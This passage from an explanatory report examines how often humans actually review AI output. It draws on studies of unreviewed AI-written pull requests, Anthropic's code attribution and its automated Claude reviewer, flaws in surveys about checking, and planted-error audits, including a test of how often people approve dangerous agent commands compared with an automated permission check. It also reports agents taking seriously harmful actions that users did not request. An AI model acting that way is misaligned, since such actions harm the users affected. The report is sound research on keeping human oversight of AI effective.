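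The 12% and 34.5% figures come from the same projects but weight them differently and cover different time spans. The 12% figure pools all merged agent-written pull requests from February 2026, so the busiest projects count most. The 34.5% figure, from the breakdown by participant, counts each project equally and covers the whole period, including the months when review was rare.

Including hobby projects lowers the review rate. When Amplifying included projects of every size, the share of Devin's merged pull requests with a human reviewer dropped from 32% to 13.3%, and Cursor's from 70.7% to 40%. People who work alone have no colleague to ask for a review, so their projects are weak evidence about organizations. Requiring a minimum number of stars removes many of these projects, but a popular project can still have a single maintainer.

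The 12% figure is the best guide to how often established public projects now merge AI-written code with no recorded human involvement. It is recent, covers only merged code and comes from a large sample. But it leaves out any change with even slight recorded human involvement. Studies that don't count the author's own involvement as review suggest that most AI-written changes in public projects still have no record of a second person looking at them.

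### AI code under human names

All of these estimates depend on recognizing AI-written code, much of which has no obvious label. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, which sets up resources such as servers, networks and access permissions. The researchers first identified agents from accounts and descriptions, then searched the individual saved changes for traces such as a line crediting an AI as co-author.

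The researchers found 10,779 pull requests that disclosed an agent and 27,842 that did not but contained traces of one. A study that looked only at accounts and descriptions would have missed the second group, 72% of the total. After the researchers removed conventional bots, such as those that update software packages, 12.3% of the pull requests that appeared to be human contained AI traces. The true share is probably higher, because developers can delete these traces or paste in chatbot code that contains none.

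Unidentified AI code also distorts the human baseline. Suppose 123 of 1,000 apparently human pull requests were written by AI, and 140 of the 1,000 (14%) had no review. If half of the AI ones had no review, they would account for about 61 of the 140. The rate for the 877 written by people would then be about 9%, not 14%. Comparing known AI code with apparently human code would therefore understate the difference between AI and human code.

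The infrastructure data also show that comparisons across projects can mislead. Within the same project, undisclosed agent-written pull requests were 4.0 percentage points less likely to merge than human-written ones. Across all projects, however, 87.4% of them merged, compared with 78.9% of the human-written ones, because developers tended to use agents in projects that merged most pull requests anyway. Review rates could vary across projects in the same way.

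### Fast merges and passing tests

Pull requests written by AI agents merge quickly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time from opening to merging for these pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the median for human-written pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. In Amplifying's sample, which includes smaller projects, the typical time was still under an hour for most agents.

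Merge time is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the code. GitHub starts timing when the pull request opens, and by then a developer may have watched an agent write the code and read all of it. A claims handler, by contrast, first sees the AI's draft in the queue. Code merged in 20 minutes may therefore have had more than 20 minutes of checking. A slow merge doesn't show careful review either. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the earlier half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half, while writing fewer comments. The researchers think the pull requests probably spent the extra time waiting in a queue.

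A project with thorough automated tests may also merge code quickly because the tests have already caught the errors its maintainers worry about. The remaining risk depends on what the tests cover.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that were supposed to make software run faster, all of which included a new or altered test. Only 18 met the researchers' standard for delivering the promised improvement. Three others helped less than promised, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 14 of the 30, the software behaved differently on inputs that the tests had not covered.

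These results probably understate how well tests work for other kinds of changes, because ordinary tests check whether code gives the right answer, not how fast it runs. Only 11% of the 1,262 agent-written speed fixes in the study included a performance test or benchmark. A changed result on an unusual input also may not matter to users.

One of the fixes shows that a record of human review does not guarantee that anyone checked a change's main claim. Devin proposed a change to the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that it made a slow function 85 times faster. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and it was merged 1.1 hours after opening. Every study of review rates would count this change as reviewed by people, and they evidently read some of it, but nobody reported repeating the speed measurement.

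### Review at a company with 802 developers

Public projects may be a poor guide to companies, because companies can require approvals and pay people to give them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the internal records of a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company had roughly reached it by April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

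Review changed greatly over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

By the end, 32% of pull requests had no human review. Since 84% had an AI review, at most 16% had neither kind, so AI was the only reviewer for between 16% and 32% of all pull requests. Between 24% and 36% of the company's AI-written pull requests had no recorded human review, depending on how many of the 10% without the AI label also had none. The lower figure assumes that all of that 10% lacked human review, which leaves AI-written pull requests as 22 of the 32 percentage points.

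The percentages understate the change because the company was also producing far more code. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the starting percentages held in early 2025, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The company does not seem to have singled out AI-written code for lighter review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the goal was announced, AI-labeled pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. Review declined overall. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold,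 so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

The company responded to the backlog by sending a smaller share of changes through detailed review, rather than by adding reviewers or reading faster. Toward the end, it began letting some changes pass with an AI review and automatic approval. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

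These records also show that the rate of human review at a single company can depend heavily on how review is defined. The rate is 68% if silent approvals count as review, but about 21% if a comment is required, as in Duma and colleagues' definition. Neither figure measures the share that someone read closely.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects, including those that take months to appear. The company also had unusually favorable conditions, with many new projects and no limit on staff's use of AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

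### What AI companies report

AI developers publish some of the highest figures for AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. This figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Other software generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude, so people wrote less than 20% of the merged code.

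An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. This is good evidence that the reviewer adds something, because the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs. But the result doesn't show that the reviewer could replace those checks, because the sample contained only bugs that people had missed, and the AI might miss bugs that people caught. The one-third figure also doesn't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

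Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as many lines at the same speed would take 40 hours a week. The company could avoid that increase by having engineers read faster, read a smaller share of the code or rely more on the AI reviewer, but the last two options would leave some code that no person had read.

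The growth in code is also a poor measure of how much more work gets done. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this figure that researchers' output more than doubled, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Other METR staff disagree with the analysis. If the AI writes longer code to do the same job, output has grown less than Kwa estimated, but reviewers still have to read all the extra lines.

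The team behind Claude Code has Claude write roughly 90% of its code and says nobody keeps a complete picture of how the program works, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Counting review rounds would make that change look exceptionally well checked, even if no person had read it.

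In September, Campbell (2026) reported another figure from the company in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The 26% does not contradict the 80% or mean that Claude's share of the code has fallen, because an engineer can lead a project in which Claude writes every line. None of these percentages measures how much of the merged code an engineer read, and developers' own estimates of their reading may be unreliable.

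## Can employees' own reports of checking be trusted?

Logs rarely show whether a person read something, so an organization may ask its staff instead. A survey can also cover what the insurer's software never records, such as a handler's use of a chatbot on their phone or a policy clause they know by heart. But the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and people may not know how carefully they worked, or may not want to say.

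### Ever, always and how often

Suppose every handler on the claims team opens three of every four drafts and approves the fourth from the queue screen. That matches the team's 2,500 unopened drafts out of 10,000. If all the handlers answer honestly, three similar questions give very different results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Have you ever approved a draft without opening it? | 100% say yes |
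| Do you always open the draft? | 0% say yes |
| What share of drafts do you open? | 75% on average |

Replacing "open" with "check" adds another problem, because handlers may interpret "check" differently. The team compares only 4,000 letters with the policy, so handlers who think checking means comparing would answer 40% to the third question, while those who count reading the letter as checking would answer 75%.

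One widely quoted figure on unchecked AI output comes from a question like the first. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% of employees said they had used AI output in their work without evaluating it (Melbourne Business School, *Key findings on AI at work and in education*). The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*), between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

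That 66% can include people who relied on AI output without checking it a few times as well as people who do it every day. But IT Brief Australia reported that 66% of employees "rely on AI-generated outputs without verifying accuracy", which describes a habit. KPMG helped fund the study and sells advice on adopting AI, though the university's researchers ran the study independently.

The reported share also depends on which answers are counted. The study's questions about reliance began "At your work, how often have you…" and offered answers from "never" to "very often". The 43% of employees counted as having felt unable to complete their work without AI answered "sometimes" or more often. Including the 23% who answered "rarely" would raise the share to 66%.

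Asking employees whether they have ever relied on unchecked AI output also partly measures how much they use AI. Someone who skips the check on 2% of outputs has an 18% chance of skipping at least one check over ten uses, but an 87% chance over a hundred. This could explain some of the difference between countries in University of Melbourne and KPMG's results, where the share who had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy was 57% in Australia and 78% in China. Chinese employees may check less, use AI more, or be more willing to admit that they did not check.

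One group of employees can also report both more lapses and more care than another. Among employees with AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without it. But trained employees were more likely to say they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Gillespie and colleagues found that differences in how often people used AI did not fully explain the higher rate of reported lapses. Trained employees may trust AI more, or they may be better at recognizing a lapse.

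### Two surveys that seem to conflict

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) asked more than 1,100 professional software developers a question of the second kind, and 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). ITPro left out "always" when it reported that "fewer than half say they review it before committing", which puts a developer who reviews nine changes in ten into the same group as one who reviews none. Sonar sells a code-checking product, SonarQube, and a chapter of the report promotes it as the "essential verification layer for AI code", so the company benefits if readers believe that developers check too little.

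The 48% seems to conflict with a survey by Omni Calculator, a calculator website. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the more than 400 engineering professionals and students surveyed verify AI output before relying on it. The word "always" may account for much of the gap, though engineers could also be nearly twice as careful as programmers.

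A third survey shows how large that effect can be. The Conway Daily Sun's *Two-thirds of workers don't always check what AI tells them* reports on 500 US workers who use AI. The law firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned the survey, which took place on 1 September 2026 on the online platform Pollfish. It asked how often people independently verify an AI answer before acting on it or passing it along. In reply, 35% said always, 33% usually, 26% sometimes and 6% rarely or never. The same answers support three different figures:

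| Who counts as verifying AI answers | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Those who always do | 35% |
| Those who always or usually do | 68% |
| Those who do so at least sometimes | 94% |

Sonar's 48% corresponds to the first row. Omni Calculator's figure is close to the third, and would fit there if respondents who verified output only some of the time still said they verified it. The two surveys also covered different work, and an engineer can redo a calculation by hand more easily than a programmer can prove that code is correct.

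Headlines usually leave out such distinctions. On 19 October 2026, TechRadar published Cawley (2026), *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*. Ten days later it published Cawley (2026), *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, whose headline added that "barely any workers are verifying" what AI tells them. Both headlines could be true, because people can spend hours fixing obvious faults without verifying anything that looks plausible. But "barely any" could mean that few workers verify every answer or that few verify any. The second reading would contradict the Kolmogorov Law survey, in which only 6% said they rarely or never verify.

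Who answers a survey matters as much as how the questions are worded. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025 for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*. In the results, 40% said they review AI output every time, 25% most of the time and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% said they usually trust it as it is. Yet 59% said they had not used AI tools for work. The report doesn't specify whether the review figures cover only the roughly 400 people who had, or also include people imagining what they would do.

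Some surveys that appear to measure checking measure attitudes instead. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a later Resume Now survey in which 97% of workers said they rely first on their own judgment or that of colleagues. This concerns where people turn first, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that 35% seldom review what the AI gives them. In HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*, 70% of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work defined reliable AI as AI plus some human review. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%), but developers who distrust a tool can still merge its code without reading it when a deadline is close.

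### Which way the answers lean

Checking is part of many people's jobs, so they have a reason to overstate it. In the Kolmogorov Law survey, 40% of the 173 people who said they always verify AI answers also said they had accepted one they suspected was wrong. Some of them may have tried to verify the answer, been unable to tell whether it was right, and accepted it anyway. Others probably used "always" loosely. Only about 104 of the 500 workers surveyed, or 21%, said they always verify and did not report accepting a suspect answer.

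Employees are likely to feel more pressure to overstate their checking when their employer asks. In the same survey, 22% of workers said their employer had a written policy requiring verification. If the insurer has such a policy, a handler who admits to approving unopened drafts is admitting to breaking it.

People who hide their AI use may also distort the results by saying that they don't use AI. They then never get the questions about checking, so the total leaves out their unchecked output.

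Employees who exaggerate their AI use inflate the reported amount of AI output, which can make the unchecked share look smaller. Suppose a programmer makes 40 changes with AI and merges 10 of them (25%) unread. To impress a manager, the programmer also credits AI with 20 changes written by hand, and truthfully reports knowing every line of those. The reported share of unchecked AI changes is then 10 out of 60, or 17%.

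DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, asks developers at more than 400 companies how much of their code AI writes. Its report *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) found that the average rose from 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 51.9% in the second. DX warns that developers may report too much if they think AI use counts toward their performance, and too little if agents work without their involvement. It therefore treats the figure as an estimate of how much work developers delegate to AI, not as a literal share of the code. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, also reports that employees have been lying about how much AI helps them.

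Even a trend in admissions can be misleading. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reports a survey of 2,037 working US adults for WalkMe, which sells software to help staff use digital tools. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Fewer people may have done it, or more may have come to regard AI-written work as their own. WalkMe leans toward the second explanation in its press release, describing workers as "becoming more comfortable" rather than more deceptive.

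Memory also causes errors, though it is harder to predict in which direction. A handler who approved 300 drafts last week cannot recall each one and will probably answer from a general impression, which may come from an ordinary day or from the one draft that caused a complaint. People may also never learn about their mistakes. In the Kolmogorov Law survey, 30% said that a wrong AI answer had caused a problem in their work, and another 24% were unsure whether one had.

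Because people are reluctant to report their own lapses, surveys can ask about their colleagues instead. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 47% of employees admitted using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen others do so. The gap does not prove that people were hiding their own behavior, because several people can see the same lapse. If one handler in a team of eight approves drafts unread and the other seven notice, 12.5% of the team has done it and 87.5% has seen it. In an April 2026 survey by Founder Reports, 45% of workers said they had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI. This figure needs similar caution because it counts people who made repairs, not pieces of faulty work, and they could only repair the faults they noticed.

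### Honest answers can still be wrong

A 2025 trial by METR compared developers' impressions of their own work with measurements. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

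AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect on speed today. The more lasting finding is that skilled people doing familiar work could be wrong even about whether a tool had helped them. The trial did not cover how carefully they checked the AI's code, so it gives no estimate of how far people misjudge their own checking.

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. Some had done so knowingly, because the task mattered little or they were short of time. Others noticed only later. One said that on very busy days they might stop thinking about the output without noticing. A survey can ask people about their deliberate lapses, but it will miss any they never noticed.

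The interviewees associated careless use with short prompts, skimmed summaries, approving commands without examining them, and watching YouTube while an agent worked. None of these signs is reliable alone. A short prompt may come from someone who knows exactly what they want, and a long conversation may be mostly repeated requests to fix whatever went wrong.

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. The researchers compared these ratings with a record of what each person did.

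Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign of success. They rated it 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left the hidden defect in place. After they saw their results halfway through, their average confidence on tasks with hidden defects barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, although they found more of the defects.

Nearly everyone could have said truthfully that they had checked. The record of the 71 attempts with a hidden defect and a usable result shows how little that answer would reveal:

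| What the participant did | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
| Then fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. Many of the unsuccessful checks were generic, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or telling the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, but testing a canceled charge would not.

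Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing a person's work on different tasks. When participants gave themselves a higher rating than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. Of the sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough for the one they fixed, and only one rated themselves less thorough. But people with higher average ratings did not do significantly more checking than people with lower ones. The insurer should therefore take notice if a handler's ratings drop from 5 to 3, but should not conclude that a handler who reports a 5 is more careful than one who reports a 3.

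Physical measurements were not a dependable substitute. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successful checks from failed ones, and patterns in eye movements mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures. Time was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of that difference may be the time the repair took. Participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), so software that treats pauses as idleness could have rated them as less engaged.

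The tasks were short, the participants were aged 19 to 35, and nothing important depended on the code. Professionals reviewing their own company's work might check better or judge themselves more accurately. But the experiment shows that people can sincerely report checking without having examined the thing that was wrong.

### Ask about the last draft

The claims team could get better answers by asking about a particular draft instead of habits. Answering "Did you open the policy for the last draft you approved?" requires little memory and doesn't depend on what each employee means by "usually". If the insurer asks at random times, the answers also estimate the share of approved drafts for which employees opened the policy, which is the quantity it wants.

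The insurer has to weight the answers by workload. Suppose one handler approves 2,000 drafts and opens half of them, while another approves 1,000 and opens them all. Over many surveys, the first handler reports an unopened draft half the time and the second never does, for an average of 25%. But 1,000 of the 3,000 drafts, or 33%, went out unopened. People who skip checks get through more work, so counting each person equally tends to understate the share of drafts that go out unopened.

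Follow-up questions should ask what the handler did. "What did you compare the letter with?" is better than "Did you check it?" because an answer such as "nothing, I just reread it" shows that the check would miss an invented exclusion.

The insurer could extend this approach with a short diary, in which handlers answer two or three questions each day for two weeks about one randomly chosen draft, soon after approving it. The insurer could then see whether each handler checks less on busy days. The results in *Looks Fine to Me* support this kind of comparison. The main drawback is that handlers who expect a question about their checking may check more carefully. Choosing the draft only after its approval and keeping the diary short reduce this effect but don't remove it.

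### Protecting people who admit to a lapse

Handlers may still lie if they fear the consequences of telling the truth. A method called randomized response protects them by adding chance to the answers. Suppose the insurer asks 600 employees in several departments whether they used their last piece of AI output without checking it against any source. Each employee privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one must answer yes, those who roll a six must answer no, and everyone else answers truthfully. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes is an admission or was required by the die.

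The insurer can still work out the overall rate. If p is the true share of employees who did not check, the expected share of yes answers is:

share answering yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × p

If 200 of the 600 employees answer yes, the die forced about 100 of those answers, and it forced about 100 other people to answer no. That leaves about 100 yeses among about 400 truthful answers, so p is about 25%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error here is nearly six percentage points either way, compared with about three and a half for a direct question answered honestly. For the eight handlers on the claims team, it would be about 50 points, too large for the method to be useful. Some employees may also distrust the procedure and answer no whatever they roll, which would make the estimate too low.

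### Comparing answers with the log

Where a log exists, the insurer can check handlers' answers against it to measure how inaccurate the answers are. Suppose it asks handlers about 200 randomly chosen drafts shortly after they approve them. They say they opened the policy for 180, but the log shows that they opened it for only 130. If all 130 are among the 180, the handlers admitted to 20 of the 70 cases in which they didn't open the policy. The share of drafts approved without opening the policy would be 10% based on the survey alone, but 35% based on the log.

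The insurer could then treat similar surveys in departments without such logs as likely to understate the problem. It should not simply multiply their figures by 3.5, because staff elsewhere may have different reasons to distort their answers. Some of the 50 disagreements may also be misunderstandings. A handler who knew the policy wording by heart might have said yes without opening the file, so the insurer should ask about a sample of the disagreements before treating them as false reports.

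Randomized response can't protect answers that are linked to logs, because someone has to know which answer belongs to which draft. An outside researcher could instead match answers to drafts using code numbers and give managers only the totals. Handlers would need to know about the arrangement in advance, which would probably make their answers more accurate than those in an ordinary survey.

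## Can planted errors and blind audits measure checking directly?

An override log cannot give the catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the approved drafts were wrong. An organization can estimate the catch rate, d, by inserting drafts it knows are wrong and measuring the share that reviewers stop.

Suppose the insurer slips 200 wrong drafts into the claims team's queue over a month and the handlers stop 40 of them, so d is about 20%. They also rejected 200 of the month's 10,000 real drafts. A specialist re-examines those 200 and finds that 100 were wrong and 100 were fine. If the 100 are 20% of the real errors, then:

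real errors = 100 / 0.20 = 500

escaped errors = 500 − 100 = 400

The 2% override rate alone was compatible with either 20 or 900 escaped errors. With 200 planted errors, the margin of error on d is plus or minus five to six percentage points, which narrows the number of escaped errors to between roughly 300 and 600.

The specialist's work on the rejected drafts could not have produced this estimate without the planted errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran into the same limit when testing an AI system that looks for mistakes in published research. The researchers judged 316 problems the system had flagged in 60 papers, which showed how often its flags were right. To learn what share of mistakes the system found, they had to plant 90 mistakes in 15 papers.

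Planted errors alone are not enough either, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch all 200. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore gave AI reviewers three copies of each paper with a few planted errors in each, plus a clean copy to count false alarms. The insurer can get its false override rate from the specialist's review. Handlers wrongly rejected 100 of about 9,500 correct drafts, or 1.1%.

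### Planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones

The estimate of 400 assumes that handlers find planted and real errors equally easily. If they catch 20% of the planted errors but only 10% of the real ones, there were 1,000 real errors and 900 went out.

The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose half of the planted errors were wrong names, of which handlers caught 36 out of 100, and half were invented exclusions, of which they caught 4 out of 100. If the 100 real errors they caught were 60 wrong names and 40 invented exclusions, the estimated totals are about 167 wrong names (60 / 0.36) and 1,000 invented exclusions (40 / 0.04), or nearly 1,170 real errors rather than 500. The estimate for exclusions is based on only four caught plants, so the insurer would need to plant more exclusions before trusting it.

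Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers showed such differences. The reviewers corrected 89% of the planted figures that belonged to another company, an error that left the same number in the brief twice, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. Omissions may be the hardest to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. A test that used only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness.

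Clumsy wording can also give away a planted error. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI to insert contradictions into research papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

The insurer could plant real errors instead of inventing them, by reusing wrong drafts that its AI produced, with the names and dates changed. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes one such error, a splint that the AI made up. But an organization can only reuse errors that somebody has found, so its collection will lack those hardest to notice.

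### A dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

Anthropic used a planted error to test how carefully people approve an AI agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also put the same commands through the automated check it was about to make the default.

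| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well at any point. Some of the testers' decline may be because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the testers who reach the later ones.

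The testers also had little reason to be careful, because a command that wrecked the study's environment would have had no consequences for them, while a developer who deletes a company's database may lose a job. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and people usually take more care when observed. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing it, but a poor estimate of how often developers do so in their own work.

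Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It built the check to block destructive commands and tested it on clearly dangerous ones, so the test suited the product. It didn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. The payroll company Gusto, which uses the check, found that it refused something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't show how many refusals were justified.

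### Can removing human approval be safer?

Anthropic concludes that the automated check is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That conclusion would hold even if developers with something at stake caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, because they would still let through 46%, compared with the automated check's 11%. Keeping the testers' approval on top of the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

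Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, perhaps based on the work they were doing, and an AI model graded the harm.

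The conclusion is therefore plausible for routine approval of one command after another, where the 97% approval rate suggested that people were paying little attention. It does not extend to every kind of human review, and Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. An insurer that wanted to replace its handlers' approval with software would need to test the software with its own planted errors, because a check that catches a command to delete a database might miss an invented flood exclusion.

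The insurer could also keep human review but check fewer drafts more carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action when the volume is high. Suppose a handler who spends six minutes on a draft catches 90% of errors. If the team checked a random 23% of drafts this way before release and sent out the rest unread, it would stop about 21% of all errors, slightly more than the 20% it stops now. The checks would take 230 hours a month. Checking riskier drafts instead of random ones should stop more errors, provided the insurer can tell which drafts are risky.

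### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used planted errors with security screeners, whose whole job is checking. While a screener inspects X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of them. If the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. This method, called threat image projection, lets screeners practice finding things they almost never see and gives managers a catch rate for each person. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

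*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. For the study, 51 screeners also rated 600 of the images. According to their ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon in a bag.

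If screeners caught all the unrealistic images, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The unrealistic images probably inflate the rate by less than that, because screeners at work have less time to look for flaws than the raters did. But real weapons may be harder to find than even realistic projections, since smugglers try to hide them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites research in which baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of targets. The gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat 88% as the catch rate for real threats, though it doesn't measure how easy the projected images are, because the figures come from different tests.

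### Rare errors are easier to miss

Airports add false threats partly because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

The catch rate can therefore fall as an AI system improves. When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe's experiment, missed targets became only about 12 times rarer, falling from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%. An insurer that measured d when its AI was new and assumed the same value a year later would probably overestimate how much its handlers catch.

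*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say one was present (a shift in bias), but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things (their sensitivity). The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. Handlers rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect may be weaker in an office than in many laboratories. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which suggests the published average is somewhat too high.

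Planting errors makes errors more common, so it changes the behavior it is meant to measure. If the AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 drafts, planting 200 more multiplies the number of wrong drafts by five. Handlers who notice the increase may start checking more carefully.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found such an effect among 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. All of them did extra trials with feedback. For 50 students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials through the task, each containing a T. The other 52 did their extra trials in one batch, and only half of those trials contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra trials. When another group had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials.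 If the insurer plants wrong names, handlers might therefore get better at spotting wrong names but improve little at spotting invented exclusions. A letter search is much simpler than reading a policy, so the effect on handlers could be weaker or different.

Planting errors may not be justified if the only aim is to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image.

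### Blind audits of finished work

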